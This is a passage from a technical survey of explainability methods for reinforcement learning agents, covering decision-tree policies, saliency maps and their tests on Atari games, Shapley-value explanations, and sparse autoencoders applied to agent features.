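| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Vos and Verwer count 11 wins for OMDT over VIPER in 13 tasks, but three of these are ties. VIPER did better in tic-tac-toe, where two hours wasn't long enough for OMDT, and very slightly better in a computer maintenance task. They also tried Silva and colleagues' trees, which did no better than random play.

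Copying a teacher can waste a small tree's leaves, as happened on the large frozen lake, where the agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The teacher often goes through the right side of the lake, so VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy what the teacher does there. But VIPER's own tree almost never reached that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. VIPER failed on the XOR task for a different reason. It uses the CART algorithm, which chooses tests one at a time, and in XOR no single test helps until a second one follows it.

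OMDT's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and it needs a complete model, which few real tasks have. *In Search of Trees* (2024) runs the environment instead of using a model, and finds the tree that reaches a goal in the fewest steps. It works only if the environment has no randomness, and the user has to choose the possible thresholds and starting states.

*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) keeps the complete model but splits the problem into smaller ones. It calculates the value of each state under the current tree, then searches for the tree with the best next actions, assuming those values stay fixed. This assumption makes the search much easier because the states no longer depend on one another. SPOT repeats the two steps until time runs out.

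The new tree is optimal only for that step. Its values assume that the old tree chooses every action after the first, so repeating the process may not lead to the best tree overall. Xiong and colleagues prove that it does if a tree of the allowed size can represent an optimal policy, but often none can. In the experiments they also gave every state equal weight, so SPOT could waste leaves on states the tree rarely visits, as VIPER did on the lake.

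Xiong and colleagues compared SPOT with OMDT on nine tasks with up to 7,958 states, again with trees of depth three, and gave each method an hour. SPOT did better on five tasks and worse on four. When it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it did better on five, equally well on one and worse on three. The biggest improvement was in a network protocol task called firewire, where the score rose from 0.05 to 0.64, which they report as a gain of 1,202%. They also report a gain of 506%, but that is a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029, which is still close to zero. SPOT makes larger problems practical in some cases, but it doesn't reliably find better trees than OMDT.

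### What the tree leaves out

A tree trained directly on reward has no teacher whose behaviour it could fail to match. A tree copied from a neural network also describes the agent exactly if it replaces the network, but researchers then use a different policy from the one they optimised. In Marton and colleagues' Pendulum task, the neural network scored −169 in validation, while the tree copied from it scored −854 in the final test. SYMPOL, which trains a tree directly on reward, scored −305 in validation and −323 in the test. Soft trees lose this advantage when researchers convert them to trees with hard splits, because the converted tree is no longer the policy that was optimised.

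As with ProRL's coefficients, reading the tree doesn't explain why its numbers have the values they do. One of SYMPOL's CartPole trees first tests whether the pole's angular velocity is at most −0.8, and nothing in the tree shows why the threshold isn't −0.7. OMDT's proof doesn't explain the numbers either, because it shows only that no other tree of the same size scores higher.

The tree only compares coordinates with thresholds, so it also doesn't contain a plan. In one of SPOT's tasks, a tiger chases an antelope around a 5 × 5 grid, and a tree with eight leaves covers all 625 states. When the antelope is near the left wall and the tiger is close enough, the tiger waits or moves vertically. Xiong and colleagues call this a "cornering strategy", which may describe the result well, but the idea of a corner is a reader's interpretation and isn't represented in the tree.

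Like copying, all these methods start from features that are already meaningful. Silva and colleagues replaced the StarCraft screen with 37 numbers, and SYMPOL's grid worlds supply named objects. The right feature can matter more than the training method. A tree with only two tests could carry out the landing-point policy if it were given the distance from the paddle to the landing point.

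## How saliency maps of a policy are computed

Decision trees need features that already have a clear meaning, but many agents receive only pixels. A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation for such an agent, and most methods leave the agent unchanged. The map is usually a colour overlay on the screen that shows how strongly each part affects the network's output. If the input is a list of numbers, the map is a list of scores.

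Most methods change part of the input and measure how an output changes. They differ in how they change the input and which output they measure, and both choices can greatly alter the map.

### Gradients

The simplest method asks how much an output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. For a network that computes Q-values, the answer comes from a linear approximation around the current state s₀:

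Q(s, a) ≈ w · s + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

The vector w has one number for each pixel, and the absolute value of that number is the pixel's saliency. One backward pass through the network computes all of these numbers, so the method is fast.

A gradient can be misleading because it describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a network's output for moving the paddle right is d/2, up to a maximum of 3, where d is the distance from the paddle to the ball's landing point. When d is 12, the output is 3, and a slightly larger or smaller d doesn't change it. The gradient is therefore 0, even though the landing point is the whole reason for the move.

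Integrated gradients can avoid this problem. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies several variants, including this one, to game-playing agents. The method averages the gradient over inputs between a baseline and the real input, then multiplies the average by the distance between the two. From a baseline of d = 0, the gradient is 0.5 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is 0.25 × 12 = 3, the full output. But from a baseline of d = 6, the output is 3 along the whole path and the score is 0 again. Whether the landing point appears to matter in this example therefore depends on which baseline someone chooses.

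SmoothGrad, another variant, averages the gradients over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats its key results with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method. This is a sensible precaution because a pattern that appears with only one method may come from that method.

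### Blurring part of the screen

Gradients can also point towards changes with no physical meaning, such as a speckle that the game would never display. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore measured the effect of a visible change, a local blur:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

Here I is the current image and A is a blurred copy of it. The mask M is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it, so only that area looks blurred. The saliency of the point is half the squared change in the policy's outputs:

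S = ½ Σ (z_a − z′_a)²

where z_a and z′_a are the outputs for action a before and after the blur. Greydanus and colleagues used the raw outputs, before the network converts them to probabilities, because these gave sharper maps. They also tested only every fifth pixel in each direction, which reduces the number of blurs for an 80 × 80 image from 6,400 to 256.

In the paddle game, suppose the outputs for left, stay and right are (0, 1, 3), and blurring the ball changes them to (1, 1.5, 1.5). The score for the ball is

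½ × (1² + 0.5² + 1.5²) = 1.75

Suppose blurring the score display changes the outputs only to (0, 1, 2.8). The display's saliency score is then ½ × 0.2² = 0.02, so the ball is bright on the map and the display is almost invisible.

A second map uses the network's estimate of the state's value, with the score ½(V − V′)². If blurring the ball lowers the estimate from V = 0.59 to V′ = 0.39, the score is 0.02. We can't compare this with 1.75 because the policy and value outputs have different scales. The two maps can also highlight different parts of the screen. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the policy map of a trained agent highlighted the ball and paddle, while the value map highlighted the corner where the agent was digging a tunnel through the wall.

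Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because a plain gray square, besides removing information, adds edges and a colour that a network might respond to. A blur makes the ball's position uncertain without adding a new object. However, it hardly changes an area of uniform colour, so the middle of a wide paddle can score close to 0 however much the agent relies on the paddle. Using a gray square there instead might give a high score.

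The agents Greydanus and colleagues studied also stored information from earlier frames, and the method blurs only the latest one. This makes their best-known example harder to interpret. In it, a Pong agent often won with a shot its opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached before such a shot, the map highlighted little except the agent's paddle, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves, which worked because the ball and the opponent were entirely predictable. But the ball's position may already have been in the agent's memory. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested interpretations of this kind and recommend using the maps to explore an agent, not to explain it.

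### Removing objects and isolating the chosen action

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, remove whole objects instead of blurring patches. Their system finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, paints over it with the background colour, and calculates

Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

where a is the action the agent chose. This score has a sign. Food in *Ms. Pac-Man* should have a positive score because removing it lowers the expected reward, while a dangerous ghost should have a negative one. Squaring the change, as in the blur method, loses this distinction. Removal also asks a different question from blurring, since a screen with no ball is not the same as a screen on which the ball is hard to locate.

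Both methods can highlight features that affect the policy's outputs but are not reasons for choosing the action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which a bishop move traps two enemy pieces. The player's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse, so both methods highlight it.

Their method, SARFA, combines two terms. The first, specificity, is the fall in the relative value of the chosen action â:

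Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), where P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

If a change lowers every Q-value by the same amount, Δp is 0. The second term, relevance, checks whether the change has also rearranged the other actions. SARFA calculates their relative values without â, before and after the change, and measures the difference D between these two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. It then sets K = 1/(1 + D), so K is 1 if the other actions keep their relative values and approaches 0 if they change a lot. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either is low:

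S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

For the ball in the paddle game, if we treat the same outputs as Q-values, the relative value of moving right falls from 0.844 to 0.384, so Δp is 0.46. K is 0.97, and S is 0.62.

The table compares the methods for four blurred parts of the screen. Blurring the counter of remaining balls lowers every output by 2. Blurring the edge of the paddle raises the output for staying but leaves the output for moving right unchanged.

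| Blurred part | Outputs afterwards | Half squared change, raw outputs | Half squared change, probabilities | Fall in output for "right" | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (1, 1.5, 1.5) | 1.75 | 0.16 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| Score display | (0, 1, 2.8) | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Balls remaining | (−2, −1, 1) | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Paddle edge | (0, 2.5, 3) | 1.13 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.38 |

The counter of remaining balls is the most important feature by two measures and has no importance by the other two. Blurring the counter doesn't change the policy's probabilities at all, so a map based on raw outputs can highlight something that has no effect on behaviour.

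The last row shows a weakness of SARFA. Puri and colleagues want features that only affect other actions to score low, but the paddle edge still scores 0.38. Perturbing the edge raises the value of staying, which lowers the relative value of moving right, and K is 0.89, too close to 1 to reduce the score much.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps by giving 15 chess puzzles to 40 players. Players solved 72.41% of the puzzles with SARFA's maps, 56.67% without a map, and 40.84% with maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method. For Iyer and colleagues' method, the results table gives 24.60%, but the text describes those maps as slightly better than none, so one of the two must be wrong. The study shows that SARFA's maps can help people find a good move. It is weaker evidence that the maps show how the chess program chose that move, because a map could highlight the pieces a human needs to notice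 without matching the program's calculation.

### Training a network to find the important region

Blurring one patch at a time doesn't show whether the highlighted parts together are enough to produce the action, so several newer methods train a second network to find a region that is enough. This network outputs a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the agent receives only the parts of the screen that the mask keeps.

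An early version is SSINet, from Shi, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*. It minimises

½ ‖f(g(s) × s) − a‖² + α ‖g(s)‖₁

where g(s) is the mask, f is the agent's policy and a is its original action. The first term penalises a different action, and the second penalises large masks. The weight α controls the trade-off. In a driving simulator, raising α shrank the highlighted region until mostly the inner sides of the lane markings and the nearest stretches of line remained. There is no single correct value of α, so comparing several maps is more informative than looking at one.

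The masked agent received more reward than the original on nine of ten driving maps. Shi and colleagues take this as confirmation that the masks highlight the relevant information, but it also means the two agents behaved differently. Hiding the background probably removed distractions that affected the original agent, and an explanation of that agent should include those distractions.

In 2025, Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, presented VisionMask, which produces a separate mask for every action. Its training has several aims:

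- With the chosen action's mask, the agent should still choose that action.
- With another action's mask, it should become less likely to.
- With only the parts that a mask leaves out, it should have no preference between actions.
- Each mask should cover a small area.

The table shows how often agents chose the same action from the masked screen as from the full one. Explainer and RISE come from image classification. Explainer also trains a network to produce masks, while RISE tries many random masks.

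| Environment | VisionMask | Explainer | RISE | Greydanus and colleagues | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Super Mario Bros.* | 95.9% | 92.2% | 80.5% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| *Enduro* | 98.7% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 27.4% | 27.9% |
| *Seaquest* | 99.6% | 95.3% | 92.0% | 44.6% | 44.8% |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 98.7% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 46.1% | 42.4% |
| *VizDoom* | 87.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% | 75.2% | 76.1% |
| Highway driving | 98.1% | 95.0% | 82.5% | 92.7% | 97.6% |

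The comparison favours the learned masks, because their training optimises almost exactly what this test measures. The older maps rank parts of the screen by importance and were not designed to filter the agent's input. The test also gives high scores to maps that keep everything. RISE, for example, scores well although its maps highlight nearly the whole screen.

A stricter test adds pixels back in order of importance and measures how quickly the probability of the chosen action rises. In *Super Mario Bros.*, VisionMask scored 67.6% on this test, compared with 49.0% for Explainer and 38.0% for RISE.

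The agent still has to receive something in place of the hidden pixels. Zuo and colleagues tried replacing them with the background colour, black, the average colour and a blur in *Super Mario Bros.* With all four, the agent chose its original action between 94% and 98% of the time. But the maps scored 62.3% on a measure of concentration with the background colour and only 28.5% with black, so using black made the explanation of the same agent much more diffuse.

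Even a mask that always preserves the action shows only that the region it keeps is sufficient for that action. If the screen showed both the ball and its shadow, either might be enough for the agent to locate the ball, and the penalty on area would favor a mask that keeps just one. The mask network also receives the whole screen as input, so it could in principle learn to produce an artificial pattern that triggers the right action instead of revealing what normally triggers it.

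In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) object to training the mask to reproduce the policy's actions. A car that steers left by 0.12 or by 0.15 avoids the same collision, so a mask that has to reproduce the exact number may highlight irrelevant details. They train the mask to preserve the reward instead, by minimising |r − r′|, where r and r′ are the rewards for acting on the full and the masked screen. The reward comes from the game and can't be differentiated, so they train the mask network by reinforcement learning too.

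Judging a mask by whether it preserves the reward works well when small differences in action don't matter, but it can hide the choice someone wants explained. In the paddle game, moving right and staying both lead to a catch, so a mask that makes the agent stay would count as a perfect explanation of why it moved right. The immediate reward is also 0 until the catch, so every mask matches it before then. Yang and colleagues extend the method to rewards over several steps, which a game like this would need.

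Some agents produce a map as they choose an action, using attention weights like those in Zambaldi and colleagues' puzzle-solving network. These weights directly affect the action, but Shi and colleagues point out that adding attention changes the agent, so the method can't explain an already trained agent.

Chen and colleagues tested how well different maps predict what an agent does. For each feature, they found the action that it supported most strongly, then predicted the agent's action by a vote among the features near the player's character. In their Atari experiments, perturbation methods predicted the agents' actions better than gradients or attention did. The researchers used their knowledge of the games to restrict the vote to nearby features, so the predictions didn't come from the maps alone.

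### Shapley values

Changing one feature at a time fails when features can replace each other. If the ball and its shadow both show where the ball is, blurring either one alone may change nothing, and both would score 0. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by considering every combination of known and unknown features. The score of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

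where n is the number of features, the sum is over all sets C that don't contain i, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. This is the same as revealing the features one at a time, recording how much the output changes when i appears, and averaging over all possible orders. The ball and its shadow would each get half the credit.

The scores always add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing. Features that always have the same effect get the same score, and a feature that never has an effect gets 0. Together with a rule for combining policies, these conditions allow only one way of dividing the credit. But they don't determine what v should measure. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate three possibilities:

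- Behaviour: the probability that the agent takes a particular action.
- Outcome: the return the agent would actually get if it had to act in this state with some features hidden.
- Prediction: an estimate of the return by an observer who knows only some of the features.

In one example, a car follows road signs, each giving a direction and a distance. The sign at the first junction reads "right, 10 miles", and the sign at the second reads "left, 2 miles". The car loses 1 point per move and earns 10 for reaching the destination, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The table gives the scores for direction and distance, which are equal in every case.

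| Junction | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

With the whole sign hidden, the car turns right half the time, which is its average over the two junctions. At the first junction, revealing either feature raises the probability of turning right to 1, so the two features share a gain of 0.5. Their outcome scores there are 0 because turning left leads to the destination by an equally long route. At the second junction, a wrong turn ends the trip with a return of −1, so a car that can't see the sign gets 4 on average instead of 9, and the features share the 5 points. The prediction scores compare the predicted returns, 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second, with their average of 8.5. They are negative at the first junction only because it is further from the destination.

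A Shapley value can therefore be correct but explain the wrong quantity. In noughts and crosses between perfect players, every game is a draw, so no square helps to predict the result and all the prediction scores are 0. But when the opponent is about to complete a line, the outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two squares in that line, which the agent has to notice to block it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), the conference paper that preceded this framework, warned that Shapley values of a value function don't explain the agent's performance.

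The scores also depend on how hidden features are treated. Beechey and colleagues average over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features. If the car's program uses only the direction, the distance still gets a score of 0.25 for behaviour, because "10 miles" reveals which junction this is. Filling in hidden features with values from any visited state instead gives the direction 0.5 and the distance 0, which matches how the program works. But this can create impossible signs, such as "right, 2 miles", and a network's response to an impossible input may mean little.

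Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical. With 36 features there are about 69 billion subsets, and each needs an average over many states. FastSVERL, by Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replaces these calculations with neural networks. To explain behaviour, it works as follows:

1. One network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities when some features are hidden. Many states look the same with those features hidden, so it learns their average.
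2. A second network learns to give each feature a score, such that the scores of any subset add up to the change in probability from knowing that subset.
3. A final correction spreads any remaining difference equally over the features, so that the total is exact.

After training, one run of the second network gives the scores for any state. On a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, the mean squared error was below 0.01. Errors in the first network made the second less accurate. Replacing the first network with a single randomly chosen matching state removed this problem and halved the training time.

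The largest Mastermind board had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training took about as many updates as for a 24-feature board, but nobody can calculate the exact values to check the results. In one position, the clues that narrowed down the code got the highest scores and the unused rows got scores near 0, which is at least plausible. Beechey and Şimşek haven't tested whether the scores help people. The board's 36 features are also far fewer than the 6,400 pixels in Greydanus and colleagues' images.

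## Tests of whether saliency maps explain behaviour

A saliency map of the paddle game will usually highlight the ball, which shows that this part of the screen affects the network's output. But an agent that works out where the ball will land could produce the same map as one that simply follows the ball, so a viewer can't tell from the map which of these explains a move to the right.

We can tell the two agents apart by changing the game, for example by making the ball drift left so that it lands where the paddle already is. Only the agent that predicts the landing point will then leave the paddle there.

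### How researchers have used the maps

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These papers made 46 such claims. In all 46, they assumed the agent was focusing on the highlighted areas, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

Some of the claims would be hard to test. One was that a *Seaquest* agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what result would prove this wrong. Another was that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when the highlighted area moves from the other cars to the display that counts down to its goal.

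One of the three tested claims, based on saliency maps, was that the *Ms. Pac-Man* agent had memorised positions. The researchers added a pellet right next to the agent's usual path. The agent went past without eating it, as expected if it had memorised its route.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every claim in the same form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. In the paddle game, the claim could be that the ball is salient, so the agent has learned to predict where it will land and therefore moves the paddle there. This claim includes a behaviour that an experiment can check.

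### Changing the game instead of the picture

An Atari game stores a state, such as object positions and the score, and draws the screen from it. Saliency methods change the screen after the game has drawn it. When they blur the ball, its stored position stays the same, and the network receives a picture that the game would never produce. The network's reaction may be due more to the strange picture than to the ball.

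Atrey and colleagues instead change the game's stored state, using Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set each variable. The game then draws a normal screen and continues from the new state, so researchers can also observe what the agent does next.

A change to the state may alter more than intended. Moving the player's character, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. Atrey and colleagues therefore look for changes that preserve the concept they want to test, such as mirroring a wall with a tunnel through it, which keeps the tunnel.

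They ran three case studies on agents trained with A2C, a policy gradient algorithm. In each, they made saliency maps by three methods: gradients, blurring and removing objects.

The first case study tested the well-known claim that *Breakout* agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The tunnel was bright on the original saliency map. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed bright wherever it was, but it became less salient when the researchers moved the bricks left and more salient when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern. The highlighting therefore depended on the tunnel's location. The researchers measured only how the map changed, so the result doesn't show where the agent was aiming.

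The second case study used *Amidar*, a maze game similar to *Pac-Man*. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. One possible reason is that the agent had memorised a route and used the score to tell how far along it was. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
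- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The score therefore did matter, as the map indicated. But the score's saliency stayed close to its original pattern under every change, so the map gave little indication of when the agent would play badly. For the maps made by removing objects, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was weak, between 0.04 and 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four.

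The third case study tested the idea that enemies in *Amidar* become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid nearby enemies. On the blur maps, closer enemies were somewhat more salient during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and salience of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations had no consistent direction, ranging from −0.13 to 0.13. Something else that varies with distance during ordinary play may have produced the original pattern.

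These experiments cover one learning algorithm and two games. The journal version of *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* points out that when a hypothesis fails, the map may have misrepresented the network, or the viewer may have misread an accurate map. Other tests check the map against the network directly, without a viewer.

### Randomising the network's weights

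*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test for saliency maps of image classifiers. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers should change the map. Suppose an agent's output for moving right is 0.5 × ball position − 0.5 × paddle position. The gradient is (0.5, −0.5), and if we replace the weights with 0.1 and 0.9, the gradient becomes (0.1, 0.9). A method that only traced the outlines of objects would fail the test because it would give the same map both times.

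*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed the test. Both adapt gradients to produce clearer pictures. But the result can depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that each contained more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label, and guided backpropagation passed.

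Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the test to deep Q-networks trained on four games. They randomised one layer after another, starting with the output layer, and compared the maps at each stage for 1,000 states per game. They tested Greydanus and colleagues' blur method, SARFA, RISE, Occlusion Sensitivity and LIME. Occlusion Sensitivity covers small squares of the screen and measures the change in the chosen action's Q-value. LIME divides the screen into regions, hides different combinations of them and fits a simple model to the results.

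Most of the maps changed considerably. The main exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when the output layer was random, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made almost no difference. Measuring the change in the chosen action's output alone, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, solved the problem. This supports Puri and colleagues' objection that the blur method highlights things that aren't specific to the chosen action.

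LIME also did poorly on one of the three similarity measures, but probably for a harmless reason. It uses the same regions before and after randomisation, so their edges always match.

Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the weights. The map could still rank the parts of the screen in the wrong order.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

A deletion test checks how a saliency map ranks pixels by removing the most salient ones first. If the map is right, the network's output should fall quickly. An insertion test, like the one Zuo and colleagues used for VisionMask, adds the most salient pixels first, so the output should rise quickly.

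Huber and colleagues used only insertion, because deletion is too similar to how these methods make their maps. They revealed 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, and calculated the area under the curve of the agent's output.

They did this for both the Q-value of the chosen action, which also reflects how good the situation is overall, and the action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the average for all actions. In the paddle game, hiding the counter of remaining balls lowered the Q-value for moving right from 3 to 1, but the action's advantage stayed at 1.67 because the other Q-values fell by the same amount.

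The table shows the average areas when black pixels hid the screen. Higher is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable. LIME's results are for one of the three ways of dividing the screen that the researchers tried. The last column shows the results of revealing pixels in a random order.

| Game and output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
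| *Ms. Pac-Man*, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| *Breakout*, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| *Frostbite*, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| *Space Invaders*, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| *Breakout*, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
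| *Frostbite*, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| *Space Invaders*, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

SARFA came first for advantage in every game except *Breakout*, where LIME did better. For Q-values, Occlusion Sensitivity came first in two games and LIME in the other two. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined highlighted the displayed score, but maps from the other methods often did. This makes sense if the score helps the network to predict reward but not to choose an action.

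The ranking changed when random noise hid the screen instead of black pixels. With noise, revealing pixels in a random order gave a higher advantage than any of the methods in *Frostbite* and *Space Invaders*. SARFA and Occlusion Sensitivity had used black patches to make their maps, which probably helped them when the test also used black. After the researchers switched SARFA to blurring, it had the best advantage results with noise in *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Frostbite*, but with black pixels it did about as badly as a random order. A map made by hiding parts of the screen therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to that way of hiding them.

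Insertion and deletion tests also alter the image rather than the state of the game. A high score is good evidence that the highlighted region affects the output, but the ball-following agent and the landing-point agent could both score well with the same map.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* used saliency maps to predict behaviour and then tested the predictions. It added up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, averaged the totals over 50 screens and tracked the averages throughout training. The screens stayed the same, so any change had to come from the network.

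In *Breakout*, agents trained with DQN or a related algorithm, QR-DQN, ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. When the colour of the bricks was changed, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

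This is much better evidence than a single map, because the saliency totals distinguished the agents that would fail from those that wouldn't. However, DQN and QR-DQN are similar algorithms, so something else they have in common might have made them fragile. The test also shows that these agents relied on the bricks' colour, but it doesn't show what they used it for.

A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls. Some agents earned nothing for hitting the second ball, and others earned a reward each time they returned it. Each agent was tested in 100 trials where it could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly chose the ball that had been more salient, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this. The main results for both games held with three other saliency methods.

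Even this kind of test compares a map with behaviour, because nobody knows the network's true reasons. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, aim to provide a case where the right answer is known. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that gradients can pass through its processor, memory and graphics chip. Their versions match a standard emulator exactly on all 64 games they tested.

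Researchers can now use a saliency method to identify which byte of a game's program produced a particular pixel, then check the result against the program. So far, Maier and colleagues have only demonstrated this with gradients, for example by tracing how the joystick affects the screen. They haven't ranked any methods. The console also isn't a neural network, so a method that works on it could still fail on an agent.

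### What the maps are useful for

Surveys have mostly accepted the criticism. Milani and colleagues call saliency insufficient for explaining reinforcement learning because the conclusions people draw from it are subjective. They base this on Atrey and colleagues' work, so their view isn't independent evidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, consider such methods useful for debugging and deciding what to investigate first, but not enough on their own to explain a network's internal computation.

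Saliency maps are still useful for suggesting which of the many possible changes to a game to try. Without the maps, the researchers might never have thought to change the displayed score in *Amidar*, which turned out to affect how well the agent played. Methods such as SARFA also answer part of the criticism, since they are less likely to highlight features that change every Q-value equally. But researchers still need to change the game, because these methods can't show what the agent uses the highlighted features for.

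### Looking for features inside the network

Researchers can look for concepts in the network's internal activity instead of asking which pixels matter. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites this activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something people can recognise.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to an agent that has to work out a hidden rule. The agent puts shapes into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move. There are two possible rules, which never put a shape in the same bucket. For example, triangles go in bucket 3 under one rule and bucket 2 under the other. The agent often starts by following one rule and switches to the other if the game rejects its move.

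The autoencoder minimises

‖ĥ − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖ℓ̂ − ℓ‖²

where h is the agent's internal activity, z is the list of features, and ℓ is the agent's scores for the possible actions. The autoencoder calculates ĥ and ℓ̂, its reconstructions of h and ℓ, from the features. The middle term keeps most features at zero.

For each shape and bucket, the researchers selected the features that, when active, coincided with the agent choosing that shape or bucket at least 80% of the time. At least one of the selected features was active in 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape and in all of those involving a given bucket. However, when at least one feature selected for a bucket was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51.3% of the time, because the features produced false positives on different decisions.

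Some individual features were easy to interpret. One was active mainly at the start of a game, when the agent put a circle in bucket 1. This move worked about half the time, which is consistent with a guess between two rules.

These features mostly describe what the agent chose, and the last term in the formula encourages that. Tan and colleagues also didn't switch any features off, so they can't say whether the agent uses them. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that, in general, a feature's activity alone doesn't show that it causes anything. Atrey and colleagues found the same problem with saliency maps, where an object can be salient without explaining the agent's behaviour. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tests for causal effects by switching off features while a robot policy is running and measuring how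 often the robot still succeeds. In some of these tests, the policy was sensitive to many features, not specifically to those linked to particular events.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, also changed features directly. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to solve maths problems, and used a single autoencoder for the original model and every later version so that each feature kept the same meaning. Only about ten features changed substantially, and those that became stronger mostly related to layout, such as the start of a new step or the edges of a formula.

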